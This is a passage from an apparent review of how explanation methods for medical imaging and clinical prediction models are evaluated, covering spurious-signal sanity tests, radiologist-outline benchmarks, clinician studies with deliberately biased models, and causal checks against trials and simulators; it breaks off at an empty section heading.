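The verification step can also be used alone, without an explanation. Mahmood, Shrestha and colleagues (2021) did this in *Detecting Spurious Correlations With Sanity Tests for Artificial Intelligence Guided Radiology Systems*, with a network that detected pancreatic cancer in CT scans. They planted no signals, but the data already contained spurious ones because the 82 normal scans and the 82 cancer scans came from different public collections, recorded on scanners from different manufacturers.

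The researchers prepared every scan in four ways and trained a network on each version:

| Version of the scan | AUC on new scans of the same version |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.95 |
| Pancreas and tumour removed | 0.97 |
| Pancreas and tumour only | 0.82 |
| Noise only | 0.98 |

The noise images came from subtracting neighbouring slices from each other, which cancels most of the anatomy, and averaging small, uniform patches of what remained. A network given only this noise should have had an AUC of about 0.5, but it did better than the network given only the organ with the cancer.

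The result without the pancreas could have other explanations, because cancer can change the surrounding tissue and the shape of the hole left by the removed organ may indicate cancer. Neither explanation applies to the noise images, so they are the more convincing test. They show that the diagnosis could be predicted from the noise, but a network trained on whole scans might not have used it. That network did, however, perform equally well on scans with and without a pancreas. All of the networks did significantly worse on 116 patients from another source.

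These tests detect a problem but don't identify its cause. Mahmood and colleagues could only list possible causes, such as the scanner, its settings and the image processing. The test sets were also small, with 17 scans in each round.

More recent work combines direct tests with maps. *Mask of Truth*, published in 2025, describes tests of chest X-ray networks with the relevant organ covered. On complete films, SHAP maps showed that a network used pacemakers as well as the heart to recognise an enlarged heart. Covering the heart exposed a fault, but the maps did not reveal its cause, as they highlighted areas near the edge of the film for no apparent reason.

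*RoentMod* (2025) adds a disease to a real chest X-ray that has no findings. Radiologists review the altered X-rays, and the study excludes any that look unrealistic or show an unintended disease. The tester then measures how much the network's predictions for other diseases change. If adding fluid around the lungs raises the predicted risk of an enlarged heart, the network treats the fluid as evidence of an enlarged heart. This kind of test can give a specific answer, but only about changes the tester thought to make.

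### From a visible tag to scanner noise

A tag is easy for a heat map to show because it has a location. If a scanner leaves a faint pattern in every pixel, a faithful map may be almost even across the image, and a radiologist would learn nothing from it. The blurred hand X-rays suggest that even a signal confined to the background can be hard to show if it changes the texture without adding a visible object.

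Clark and colleagues tested a signal that covered the whole image by darkening half of the animal pictures and lightening half of the vehicle pictures. The networks relied on this signal, since their AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when brightness no longer predicted the class. But the share of importance that the explanations gave to brightness depended mainly on how bright the test picture was, and hardly at all on whether the network had learned to use brightness.

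According to *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Puyol-Antón and colleagues, 2025), most studies that use maps to find shortcuts examine one image at a time and assume people can see the shortcut. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) proposes adding up the importance that falls on each kind of object across many images. This should help with tags that are rare or change position, but it needs software that recognises the tag as a separate object, and it doesn't help with noise.

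Other researchers plant diffuse signals to test ways of training better networks. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) adds faint noise, a fixed square or a moving square to chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. The same images would also be useful for testing explanations, because they would show how well a method that finds the fixed square still works when the signal moves or spreads out.

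A method that does well with a planted tag, and raises no false alarms on clean networks, is therefore worth using to investigate a suspected tag, pacemaker or other visible object. But that result gives little reason to trust a normal-looking map when nobody suspects a particular fault. *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) instead groups a network's mistakes by the training images that influenced them, so nobody has to name the signal in advance. This approach needs mistakes to group, however, and a network that relies on a scanner's noise may make very few until it is used at a hospital with a different scanner.

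## Clinicians' annotations and judgement as the reference

A planted signal can only test whether an explanation reveals a fault that the experimenter put there, whereas a clinician looking at a heat map could notice any kind of fault. Researchers use clinicians' judgement in three ways. Clinicians can outline the important part of a scan in advance, so that a program can measure how well each map overlaps it. They can rate finished explanations or use them to make diagnoses. They can also help design the test by telling researchers what an explanation needs to show.

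*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that clinicians' knowledge of a disease doesn't depend on the model. If two networks rely on different parts of the same image, the radiologist's outline is the same for both, so at least one network's map must lose points for not matching the outline, even if it correctly shows what that network relies on.

### Radiologists' outlines on chest X-rays

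*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) compares heat maps with radiologists on a CheXpert test set of 668 X-rays from 500 patients. Two radiologists, with 18 and 27 years of experience, outlined ten findings as the reference, and three others outlined the same findings to provide a human benchmark. The benchmark is needed because radiologists often disagree about where an abnormality ends. Even for an enlarged heart, the finding with the best agreement, the intersection over union between the two groups was only 0.72.

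The study tested Grad-CAM, a variant called Grad-CAM++, integrated gradients, Eigen-CAM, DeepLIFT, LRP and occlusion. Each map was the average over 30 trained networks, and an automatic cut-off turned it into a highlighted region. All seven methods did significantly worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM generally did best, so Saporta and colleagues examined it in more detail:

| Grad-CAM compared with the human benchmark | Intersection over union | Hit rate |
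|---|---|---|
| Average over ten findings | 24.0% worse | 29.4% worse |
| Lung lesion (largest gap) | 76.2% worse | 65.9% worse |
| Findings on which Grad-CAM was significantly worse | 5 | 7 |
| Findings on which Grad-CAM was significantly better | 2 | 0 |

Grad-CAM overlapped the reference better than the radiologists did for atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid). For consolidation, its score was 128% higher. This partly reflects how little the radiologists agreed. The score cannot exceed 1, so theirs must have been below about 0.44. Grad-CAM's advantage disappeared when the radiologists only had to mark the most representative point.

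The maps overlapped better with large findings than with long or irregular ones. The networks detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUC of 0.969, but the maps' overlap with the devices was only 0.163. Saporta and colleagues suspect this is partly because the maps are coarse. A 14-by-14 grid stretched over a film 2,000 pixels wide has cells about 143 pixels across, much wider than a catheter. A good overlap score can also be misleading for findings that are usually in the same place, such as an enlarged heart. The average mask showed this problem for pneumonia.

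### A bad map or a bad model

Saporta and colleagues caution that their scores cannot show whether the networks or the explanation methods were at fault. A hospital that assumed the network was at fault might reject a good network because the explanation method produced an inaccurate map.

A network might have recognised patients with support devices by signs other than the tubes themselves, such as the general look of a film taken at the bedside. A faithful map would then have missed the tubes. If the network did use the tubes, Grad-CAM was too coarse to show it. Covering the tubes and running the network again would help show whether it used them, but finer outlines or more radiologists would not settle this.

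Some diagnoses also depend on something that is missing. Radiologists recognise air around the lung partly because normal lung texture is missing near the chest wall, and they rule out fluid when they don't see its usual pattern. An outline of an abnormality cannot record this kind of evidence.

### Plausible maps beside wrong predictions

Saporta and colleagues found that maps overlapped the outlines better when the network was more confident, though the rank correlation was only 0.285. They suggested that maps might be safer to use alongside confident positive predictions. A doctor with a new patient must instead decide whether a sensible-looking map makes the prediction more likely to be right.

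Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested this with a convolutional network and a vision transformer. They trained both on NIH films and tested them on other NIH films and on films from Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. On 520 of the findings that radiologists had outlined for Saporta and colleagues, Grad-CAM's hit rate was 0.575 for the convolutional network and 0.381 for the transformer, compared with 0.888 for radiologists.

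New patients have no outline to compare a map with, so Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest:

enrichment = (share of the map's importance inside the chest)/(share of the image that the chest covers)

If the chest covers 60% of the image and contains 90% of the importance, the enrichment is 1.5. Radiologists' marks lay almost entirely inside the chest region, so a map with low enrichment would look wrong to a doctor.

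Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks reported were false alarms. The table gives the AUC for distinguishing correct reports from false alarms with the convolutional network, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Warning signal | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment of the Grad-CAM map | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Network's confidence | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |

Adding enrichment to an error detector based on confidence raised its AUC by at most 0.011 at any site. It lowered the AUC by 0.023 in Hanoi, where predictions with more concentrated maps were more often right, because the detector had been calibrated on NIH films, where such predictions were slightly more often wrong. Chapagai and colleagues attribute much of this reversal to differences in which findings the network reported at each hospital. The noisy NIH labels, which came from written reports, may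 also have contributed.

The maps did depend on the network, since randomizing its output layer made them uncorrelated with the originals. They gave little warning of errors because a confident false alarm needs strong evidence, which usually lies in the chest, as it does for a correct diagnosis. Heat maps may still show that a network relies on a marker in the corner of a film, but most of these errors left no such sign. A computer scored the maps, so the study didn't measure what radiologists might notice in them.

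### Neurosurgeons' ratings of brain tumour maps

Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022), in *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, used clinicians to design a test as well as to rate explanations. Their networks classified gliomas, a type of brain tumour, as lower or high grade, with an average accuracy of 88%. Each patient had four kinds of MRI image, which show different properties of the same tissue: T1, T1 with a contrast agent (T1C), T2 and FLAIR.

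Six neurosurgeons rated and commented on maps in a one-hour survey, and two also gave interviews. One said that 90% of the time spent reading such scans goes on T1C. Another gave a map 75 out of 100 because it marked the tumour well on FLAIR but should have given priority to T1C. From these comments, Jin and colleagues derived two requirements: a map should show which kinds of image the network relied on, and where the important features were in each.

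They measured the importance of each kind of image by its Shapley value, which is the accuracy it adds to the network, averaged over every order in which the kinds could be added. Suppose there are only two kinds, and accuracy is 50% with neither, 80% with T1C alone, 60% with FLAIR alone and 88% with both. T1C adds 30 points if it comes first and 28 if it comes second, so its value is 29. FLAIR's is 9. Four kinds of image require 16 such accuracy figures. The researchers then added up a heat map's positive scores for each kind of image and checked whether the totals ranked the four kinds in the same order as the Shapley values. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. A map that swaps only the top two gets (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

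This reference comes from the network, so it tests faithfulness. It has the usual weakness of removal tests, because Jin and colleagues removed an image by setting it to zero. It also gives one ranking of the images for the whole test set, but a network may rely on different images for different patients.

A second measure, modality-specific feature importance (MSFI), also takes account of location:

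MSFI = Σ φₘ × (share of the map for image m that lies inside the tumour)/Σ φₘ

where φₘ is the importance of image m. If the importances are 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 and 0, and the shares inside the tumour for the first three images are 60%, 50% and 20%, the MSFI is 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.52. On real scans this mixes faithfulness with plausibility, because the tumour outline reflects medical knowledge while the weights come from the network.

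For a purer test of faithfulness, Jin and colleagues made artificial tumours whose shape on T1C always matched the grade and whose shape on FLAIR matched it 70% of the time. When the two disagreed, the trained network followed T1C almost every time, so a faithful map had to highlight the tumour on T1C. The table shows eight of the 16 methods, ordered by the neurosurgeons' ratings from 0 to 1. The last column gives scores on a removal test, where zero means no better than removing inputs at random.

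| Method | Neurosurgeons' rating | MSFI, real scans | MSFI, artificial tumours | Order of image types | Removal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.7 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Gradient | 0.6 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.73 | 0.17 |
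| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.26 |
| LIME | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.0 | 0.04 | 0.02 | – | 0.16 |

The neurosurgeons rated SmoothGrad highest, but it came second to last of all 16 methods on the artificial tumours. They gave only 0.1 to guided Grad-CAM, which came second on that test, and to LIME, which did best on the removal test. The ratings are weak evidence about any one method, because the neurosurgeons hardly agreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Ratings from another six neurosurgeons could have put the methods in a different order.

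For most methods, maps of correct predictions had significantly different MSFI scores from maps of wrong ones. But the scores overlapped so much that Jin and colleagues doubted a doctor would see the difference. They also noticed that doctors tended to assume a map was completely faithful and to accept or reject the network's advice based on how sensible the map looked. They therefore recommend testing faithfulness before plausibility, the reverse of the order the FDA scientists proposed.

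### Organ-failure scores as a soft reference

Radiologists can outline a tumour, but to mark the important entries in 48 hours of intensive-care data, clinicians would have to judge thousands of numbers per patient. An existing clinical score can provide a rough substitute for their annotations. The SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) grades the failure of six organ systems, using measurements such as blood pressure, creatinine and platelet count.

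Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) used SOFA as "soft ground truth" in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*. Their explanation method, TI-SAE, describes a network's internal activity as a set of patterns, each involving a few measurements over a limited time. They tested it on five network designs trained on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV to predict death in hospital, readmission within 30 days or a stay of more than seven days. An explanation scored well if its highest-ranked entries were severe by SOFA's criteria.

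A random ranking had an AUC of 0.502. The highest average for any method on any network design was 0.625, so even the best explanations agreed only weakly with SOFA. Ranking methods by their agreement with SOFA also gave a different order from a removal test. On one design, a method called WinIT agreed with SOFA best, at 0.611, compared with 0.589 for TI-SAE, but removing TI-SAE's top entries changed the predictions more than twice as much as removing WinIT's.

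A low score doesn't always mean the explanation is poor. SOFA measures how ill a patient is, which should matter a lot for predicting death but perhaps less for predicting readmission. Consistent with this, TI-SAE's AUC was 0.756 for one network that predicted only death, but averaged 0.593 for the same design over all three predictions and both datasets. The networks had also learned patterns, such as stable circulation and a normal acid balance, that lowered the predicted risk of death. An explanation that correctly highlighted those normal values would score lower, because SOFA doesn't count them as severe.

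Yeo and colleagues describe the SOFA reference as a coarse proxy that treats each organ separately and cannot capture all of clinical reasoning. It is useful for finding explanations that look no better than chance, but a difference of 0.02 between two methods is not a good reason to choose one over the other.

The researchers also asked four clinicians to rate 30 descriptions that a language model had written of TI-SAE's patterns. The average ratings were between 4.07 and 4.40 out of 5. In a related comparison of written explanations for individual patients, TI-SAE no longer clearly beat ordinary importance scores once the researchers removed its pattern labels, so some of its apparent advantage came from the wording.

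### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians to reject bad advice, which ratings don't show. In this randomized study, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. They then judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

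Each participant first diagnosed two patients without help, then six with a model's predictions. For three of the six, the model was deliberately biased. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Half the participants also saw heat maps. For the biased models, the maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as the low bone density typical of old age.

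Without help, the participants' accuracy was 73.0%. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased models, clinicians were 2.3 points more accurate when they saw heat maps, but the difference was not significant (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The study doesn't rule out a modest benefit, though even a 7.2-point gain would leave clinicians less accurate than they were without the model.

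In one case published by the University of Michigan, some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it, even though the map clearly highlighted areas outside the lungs. Jabbour commented that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. A highlighted rib shows a doctor where the network found its evidence, but not that the network was using bone density to estimate age. Participants in the dog-breed study had similar difficulty rejecting a faulty classifier.

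### Later trials with clinicians

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. The median study had ten clinicians, and the reviewers judged about 60% of the studies to be at high risk of bias. Explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly. Only six studies directly measured whether explanations made clinicians less likely to accept wrong advice. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one found mixed results and one found no effect.

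The review counts 23 of 34 studies as showing that explanations improved decisions, but some of that improvement came from the predictions. One of the 23 is *Evaluating the clinical utility of artificial intelligence assistance and its explanation* (2024), in which 35 neurosurgeons graded gliomas on 25 scans each. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the network's prediction and 88.5% with a SmoothGrad map as well, so most of the gain came from the prediction. The network alone was 88.0% accurate, about the same as the neurosurgeons with both. Ud Din and colleagues also describe a study in working emergency departments, where physicians did not change their diagnoses after seeing predictions with Grad-CAM maps.

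Written explanations have had larger effects. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with or without advice from GPT-4, a language model released in 2023. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasons were 12.2 points more accurate than those with no advice and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

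Part of that advantage may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it gave its reasons step by step and in 75% when it did not. The reasons had no significant effect on cases where all versions of the advice were equally right or wrong, although this comparison left out cases in which advice could have made the most difference. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasons and 30.6% with the standard output. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians correct errors, but these figures give that conclusion little support. Radiologists did worse with a list of five possible diagnoses, following its first choice 80% of the time when that choice was wrong.

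Other details can make advice more persuasive whether or not it is right. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a language model's advice raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the advice came with a supporting citation, physicians who had been wrong adopted correct advice 77% of the time, up from 34%. But physicians who had been right resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time, down from 92%. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026), 33 physicians preferred a box around the abnormality combined with a written report. Half of the physicians trusted false diagnoses across the explanation types tested.

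*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct AI recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites skin-diagnosis experiments in which explanations made lay people rely more on the AI, while experienced physicians were better at resisting its mistakes. But it concludes that almost all kinds of explanation change how much weight clinicians give to advice without necessarily improving their ability to tell good advice from bad.

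A trial can test whether the content of an explanation matters by including false explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a control in which researchers shuffled the importance scores among the inputs of a model that recommends insulin doses, without telling the physicians. If physicians do as well with the shuffled scores as with the real ones, any benefit must come from the presence of an explanation and not from its content.

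### When to use clinicians' judgement

An explanation can be faithful but unreadable, so clinicians are needed to test whether it is useful, which the FDA scientists treat as a separate criterion. Clinicians' comments can also expose a flaw that a standard score would miss. For example, Grad-CAM produces the same map for all four MRI sequences (T1, T1C, T2 and FLAIR), so it could not show the neurosurgeons which image the network relied on.

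An explanation that disagrees with clinicians can also reveal a bad model. If the maps for a pneumonia model repeatedly highlight bones, a developer has good reason to test whether the prediction changes with the patient's age. A program that compares maps with an outline of the lungs could find this pattern across thousands of films, even if individual doctors overlook it. This check works only if the explanation method is faithful enough to show the fault and the fault lies outside the expected region. It would have missed most of the false alarms that Chapagai and colleagues studied.

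Agreement is much weaker evidence, because an explanation can match doctors' judgement without depending on the model. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a separate text generator trained on explanations written by people. It can produce a convincing explanation for a prediction, but nothing ensures that the explanation reflects how the model reached it. Choosing a heat-map method by its ratings has a milder form of the same problem, as the neurosurgeons' preference for SmoothGrad suggests.

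Haufe and colleagues objected that judging explanations by clinicians' expectations also penalizes discoveries. Suppose a network finds a real but unknown link between a subtle change in the ribs and heart failure. A faithful map would highlight the ribs and score zero against an outline of the heart. A biased network that used the ribs to estimate the patient's age could produce the same map. Radiologists could reasonably call both maps implausible, but they would need data from other hospitals and comparisons between patients of the same age to tell which network had learned something about the disease.

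## Checks against known causes of disease and treatment effect

Researchers know some causes of disease, and randomized trials have measured the effects of many treatments. These facts don't depend on any prediction model, so they could supply part of the missing reference explanation for patients. But a faithful account of a model only describes how its output depends on its inputs. That relationship can be the opposite of an input's effect on a patient, as with asthma and pneumonia. A faithful account can also highlight a consequence of the disease, like the raised blood pressure in the example from Haufe and colleagues.

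A claim about causes needs support from outside the prediction model. One source is a structural causal model, a set of equations that gives each variable a value based on its direct causes and on unrecorded factors:

Xᵣ := fᵣ(direct causes of Xᵣ, Uᵣ)

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. To predict the effect of an action, the analyst replaces the equation for the changed variable with its new value and recalculates every variable that depends on it. A randomized trial assigns treatment by chance, so that treated and untreated patients differ on average only in their treatment. A mechanistic simulator calculates a patient's course from biological rules, such as how fast tumour cells divide.

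### Advice on what to change

A counterfactual explanation, the nearest input with a different prediction, can be misleading as advice when changing one feature also changes another. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of a bank that approves a loan if salary plus five times savings reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 falls short by $25,000. According to the explanation, she would have to earn $100,000 or have $30,000 in savings. But if people save 30% of their salary, a $10,000 raise also adds $3,000 to her savings, which is enough for approval (85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000).

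Changing one input can also change others and cancel the benefit. Suppose a model's predicted risk rises with both blood pressure and creatinine. A drug that lowers blood pressure but raises creatinine might leave the predicted risk unchanged. Karimi and colleagues prove that changing just the inputs named in a counterfactual explanation will in general produce the stated result only if those inputs don't affect any others.

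*Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020) proves that even when the causal graph is known, advice to change inputs that affect other inputs cannot in general be guaranteed to work unless the true structural equations are also known. No amount or type of data removes this requirement. A simpler example than the paper's shows why. Suppose that in a trial, half of the treated patients die and so do half of the untreated patients. The drug may do nothing, or it may save everyone who would have died and kill everyone who would have lived. Both accounts fit the trial perfectly, however large it is, because no patient is observed both with and without the drug. But the drug would have saved a particular untreated patient who died only if the second account is true.

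Karimi and colleagues therefore settle for actions that probably work for the individual, or that work on average for similar people. Finding actions that work on average requires the correct causal graph but not the equations. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026) considers several candidate graphs and shows that sometimes no action works under all of them. For example, losing weight might lower a patient's predicted risk enough only if weight affects blood pressure, an effect that only some of the graphs include.

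These results are about changing a prediction, which is not the same as changing the patient's condition. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, imagine a hospital that uses symptoms to predict which visitors have COVID-19. A visitor could get in by taking cough drops, which would change the prediction but not the infection. Their method recommends only actions on causes of the real condition, such as vaccination, and requires that

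P(good outcome | do(action), the person's current data)

is high enough, where "do" means that the person actually carries out the action. This again requires causal knowledge. König and colleagues don't conclude that explanations should always describe causes. A visitor who wants to contest the decision needs an explanation that is true to the model, including its reliance on coughing.

### Real patients with simulated treatment effects

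Some models estimate causes directly. A treatment-effect model predicts how much a treatment would change the outcome of a patient with inputs x:

τ(x) = average outcome with treatment − average outcome without it, among patients with inputs x

Inputs that change this difference, such as hormone-receptor status in cancer treatment, are called effect modifiers. If age raises the risk of death equally with and without a treatment, it predicts the outcome but doesn't modify the effect. Real records never contain the difference for any individual patient, so they provide no direct check on an explanation of τ.

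In *Benchmarking Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Models through the Lens of Interpretability* (2022), Crabbé, Curth and colleagues kept real inputs and simulated the treatments and outcomes. Their data included gene measurements from 9,659 cancer patients and records of 11,400 twin births. In each dataset, they randomly chose about a fifth of the inputs to affect the outcome regardless of treatment, another fifth to affect only the untreated outcome, and another fifth to affect only the treated outcome. The last two groups are the known effect modifiers.

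They trained neural networks on these data, explained the estimated effects with integrated gradients and calculated the modifiers' share of total importance, ignoring signs. If four inputs score 3, −2, 4 and 1, and only the first two are modifiers, the share is (3 + 2)/(3 + 2 + 4 + 1) = 0.5. About two-fifths of the inputs in this benchmark are modifiers, so spreading importance evenly over all inputs would give a share of about 0.4.

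The explanations identified the modifiers less well when their effects were weak or the outcome formulas were non-linear. Weak effects are hard to find because estimation errors can be larger than the effects themselves. For example, if age adds 5 points to the risk both with and without treatment, it contributes nothing to the difference between the two risks. But if two separately trained networks estimate 5.3 and 4.8 points, age appears to modify the treatment effect by 0.5 points, which may be more than a real but weak modifier contributes.

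Explanations also got worse when treatment depended on the inputs rather than chance, especially when it went to those most likely to benefit. A skilled doctor would assign treatment this way, so hospital records may be a particularly hard case.

Models that used a single network with treatment as an ordinary input were the worst at identifying the variables that modify the treatment effect. Yet when these modifiers were weak, the same models estimated the effect with the smallest error. A model can achieve a small error in that situation by predicting almost the same effect for everyone, which doesn't show who benefits. Measuring accuracy therefore couldn't replace checking the explanations. SHAP gave nearly the same results as integrated gradients, while permutation importance did much worse.

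A low score could come from the network or the explanation method, and Crabbé and colleagues use the benchmark mainly to compare networks. Their simulated treatment decisions also depended only on recorded inputs. Real doctors respond to things they may not write down, such as how ill a patient looks, and a good score doesn't show that an explanation would still be accurate when such things affect treatment.

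### Virtual patients from mechanistic simulators

The outcome formulas in this benchmark used random weights and did not model any biology. In *Who's afraid of synthetic data?*, Vanin, Hagar and Glazier (2026) argue for simulating tissue with explicit rules for how cells divide, move, stick together and die. A researcher can run the same virtual patient with and without a treatment and compare the results, which no trial can do with a real person. Vanin and colleagues discuss using such patients to train and stress-test AI models. A researcher could also use these patients to test explanations, since the researcher knows which rule caused each difference.

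An explanation may be correct for the simulator but wrong for real patients. Suppose a simulator of blood sugar includes meals and insulin but leaves out stress hormones. A model trained on its virtual patients would learn to ignore infection, and an explanation that gave infection no importance would count as correct. In real patients, infection can raise blood sugar considerably, partly through these hormones.

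Vanin and colleagues warn that simulated data are not automatically true, and that researchers must check both the simulator and models trained on its data against independent real data. They note that the physical laws behind weather forecasting stay fixed, whereas living tissue can change its behavior in response to treatment. Repeating a test on simulators that make different assumptions about disputed biology would at least show whether an explanation method's success depends on one of those assumptions.

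### Comparisons with randomized trials

Trials provide evidence mostly about average treatment effects. An explanation of how effects differ between patients can be useful only if the model can estimate those differences. In *Causal Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Personalised Treatment Effects*, Chen, Aebersold and colleagues (2025) tested 17 methods on two trials of aspirin for acute stroke, with 19,435 and 21,106 patients. In the training data, patients for whom a model predicted harm from aspirin did have worse outcomes with aspirin than without it. This pattern disappeared in patients outside the training data, and none of the 17 methods passed validation reliably.

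Despite this failure, people may still respond differently to aspirin, because the differences may be small or depend on something the trials didn't record. But a list of effect modifiers from such a model could accurately describe what the model learned even if it learned only noise.

The preprint *LIFT* (2024) compares explanations of treatment-effect models with the published results of the four trials whose data the models used. The reference is the p-values that the trials reported for whether the treatment effect differed between subgroups, such as men and women. The table gives the rank correlation between these p-values and the models' Shapley values.

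| Trial | Treatment | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| CRASH-2 | Tranexamic acid for bleeding after injury | 0.80 |
| SPRINT | Intensive blood-pressure control, patients without diabetes | 0.60 |
| IST-3 | Clot-dissolving drug for stroke | 0.54 |
| ACCORD | Intensive blood-pressure control, patients with diabetes | 0.05 |

ACCORD reported no significant subgroup differences, so its low figure does not indicate a failure. The high figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the p-values and the Shapley values came from the same patients. If women in a trial responded better by chance, both would show that difference.

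A comparison with a separate trial is more convincing. In records of patients who received tranexamic acid before reaching hospital, the Shapley values pointed to age as an important modifier of the treatment effect, and a later randomized trial in that setting also suggested that age plays a role.

The preprint also uses its explanations to examine why blood-pressure control helped in SPRINT but not in ACCORD. When the researchers used a SPRINT patient as the baseline, blood glucose became prominent in the ACCORD explanations. This is partly a result of the choice of baseline, because the ACCORD patients had diabetes and the baseline patient did not. Excluding ACCORD patients with very high glucose led to a 39.5% increase in a measure of how well the model identified those who benefit, but the measure still reached only about 0.005, compared with 0.075 in SPRINT. Glucose may explain some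 of the difference between the trials, but these figures leave most of it unexplained.

The explanations were also unstable. Networks trained on the same trial from different random starting weights gave Shapley values whose cosine similarity was only 0.13 to 0.21. Averaging 20 networks raised this to 0.8, but averaging cannot remove an error that all the networks share.

Later studies have used explanations to propose effect modifiers that no trial has yet confirmed. *Identifying treatment-responsive patient subgroups in a neutral clinical trial*, published in 2026, reanalyzed a trial of intensive blood-pressure reduction after brain haemorrhage that found no overall benefit. SHAP and simulated changes in treatment pointed to a subgroup with higher blood pressure in whom the treatment was associated with better outcomes. The aspirin results are a good reason to wait for the validation in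 large, diverse groups of patients that the paper calls for.

Without randomization, local practice can also affect the explanation. *Comparing high-flow nasal cannula and non-invasive ventilation in critical care* reports SHAP rankings for a model that estimates the effects of two kinds of breathing support. Severity of illness and length of stay before intensive care ranked highly at one hospital, while laboratory values such as sodium were more prominent at another.

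### Checking learned causes of lung nodules

Established medical facts can provide a partial check when no trial exists. Lasko, Stead and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised discovery of clinical disease signatures using probabilistic independence*, tried to learn causes of disease from 269,099 hospital records. They assumed that each disease process has a hidden source that acts independently of the others and leaves a pattern, or signature, in the record. Their algorithm splits the data table X into two parts:

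X = AS

S contains the strength of 2,000 hidden sources in each sampled record, and A contains each source's effects on 9,195 recorded variables, including laboratory results, medications and billing codes. Even an ordinary machine-learning model that predicts disease from S describes causes under certain assumptions, including that the effects are linear and that no unrecorded factor influences both a single source and the disease.

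The researchers then predicted which of 13,252 patients with a lung nodule would receive a cancer diagnosis within three years, with an AUC of 0.788. They compared the sources with a published list of causes of nodules and found signatures for 12 of 13 malignant causes and 7 of 23 benign ones.

The figure of 12 out of 13 is too favorable because it counts four cell types of lung cancer separately. All four match the same three signatures, which distinguish locations in the lung rather than cell types. If lung cancer counts once, the result is 9 out of 10. A match also requires only that a signature for the disease exists, which is unsurprising when the records contain billing codes for that disease. The signature for sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, counts as a match even though it ranked 1,935th of the 2,000 sources by its effect on the prediction.

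As a harder test, Lasko and colleagues also examined the 20 sources that most increased the predicted risk of cancer. Six were on the published list, seven had at least moderate support in other research, three had weak or mixed support and four had none. One of those four, which was among the five most influential sources, indicated that a patient's record was short. A short record doesn't cause cancer, but it may reflect how patients reach the hospital.

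The estimated effects also differed between the three types of prediction model. Lasko and colleagues judged that the random forest's top sources made the most clinical sense. But if researchers choose a model because it agrees with medical knowledge, they can no longer use that agreement as an independent test of the model.

### When association gives the same answer

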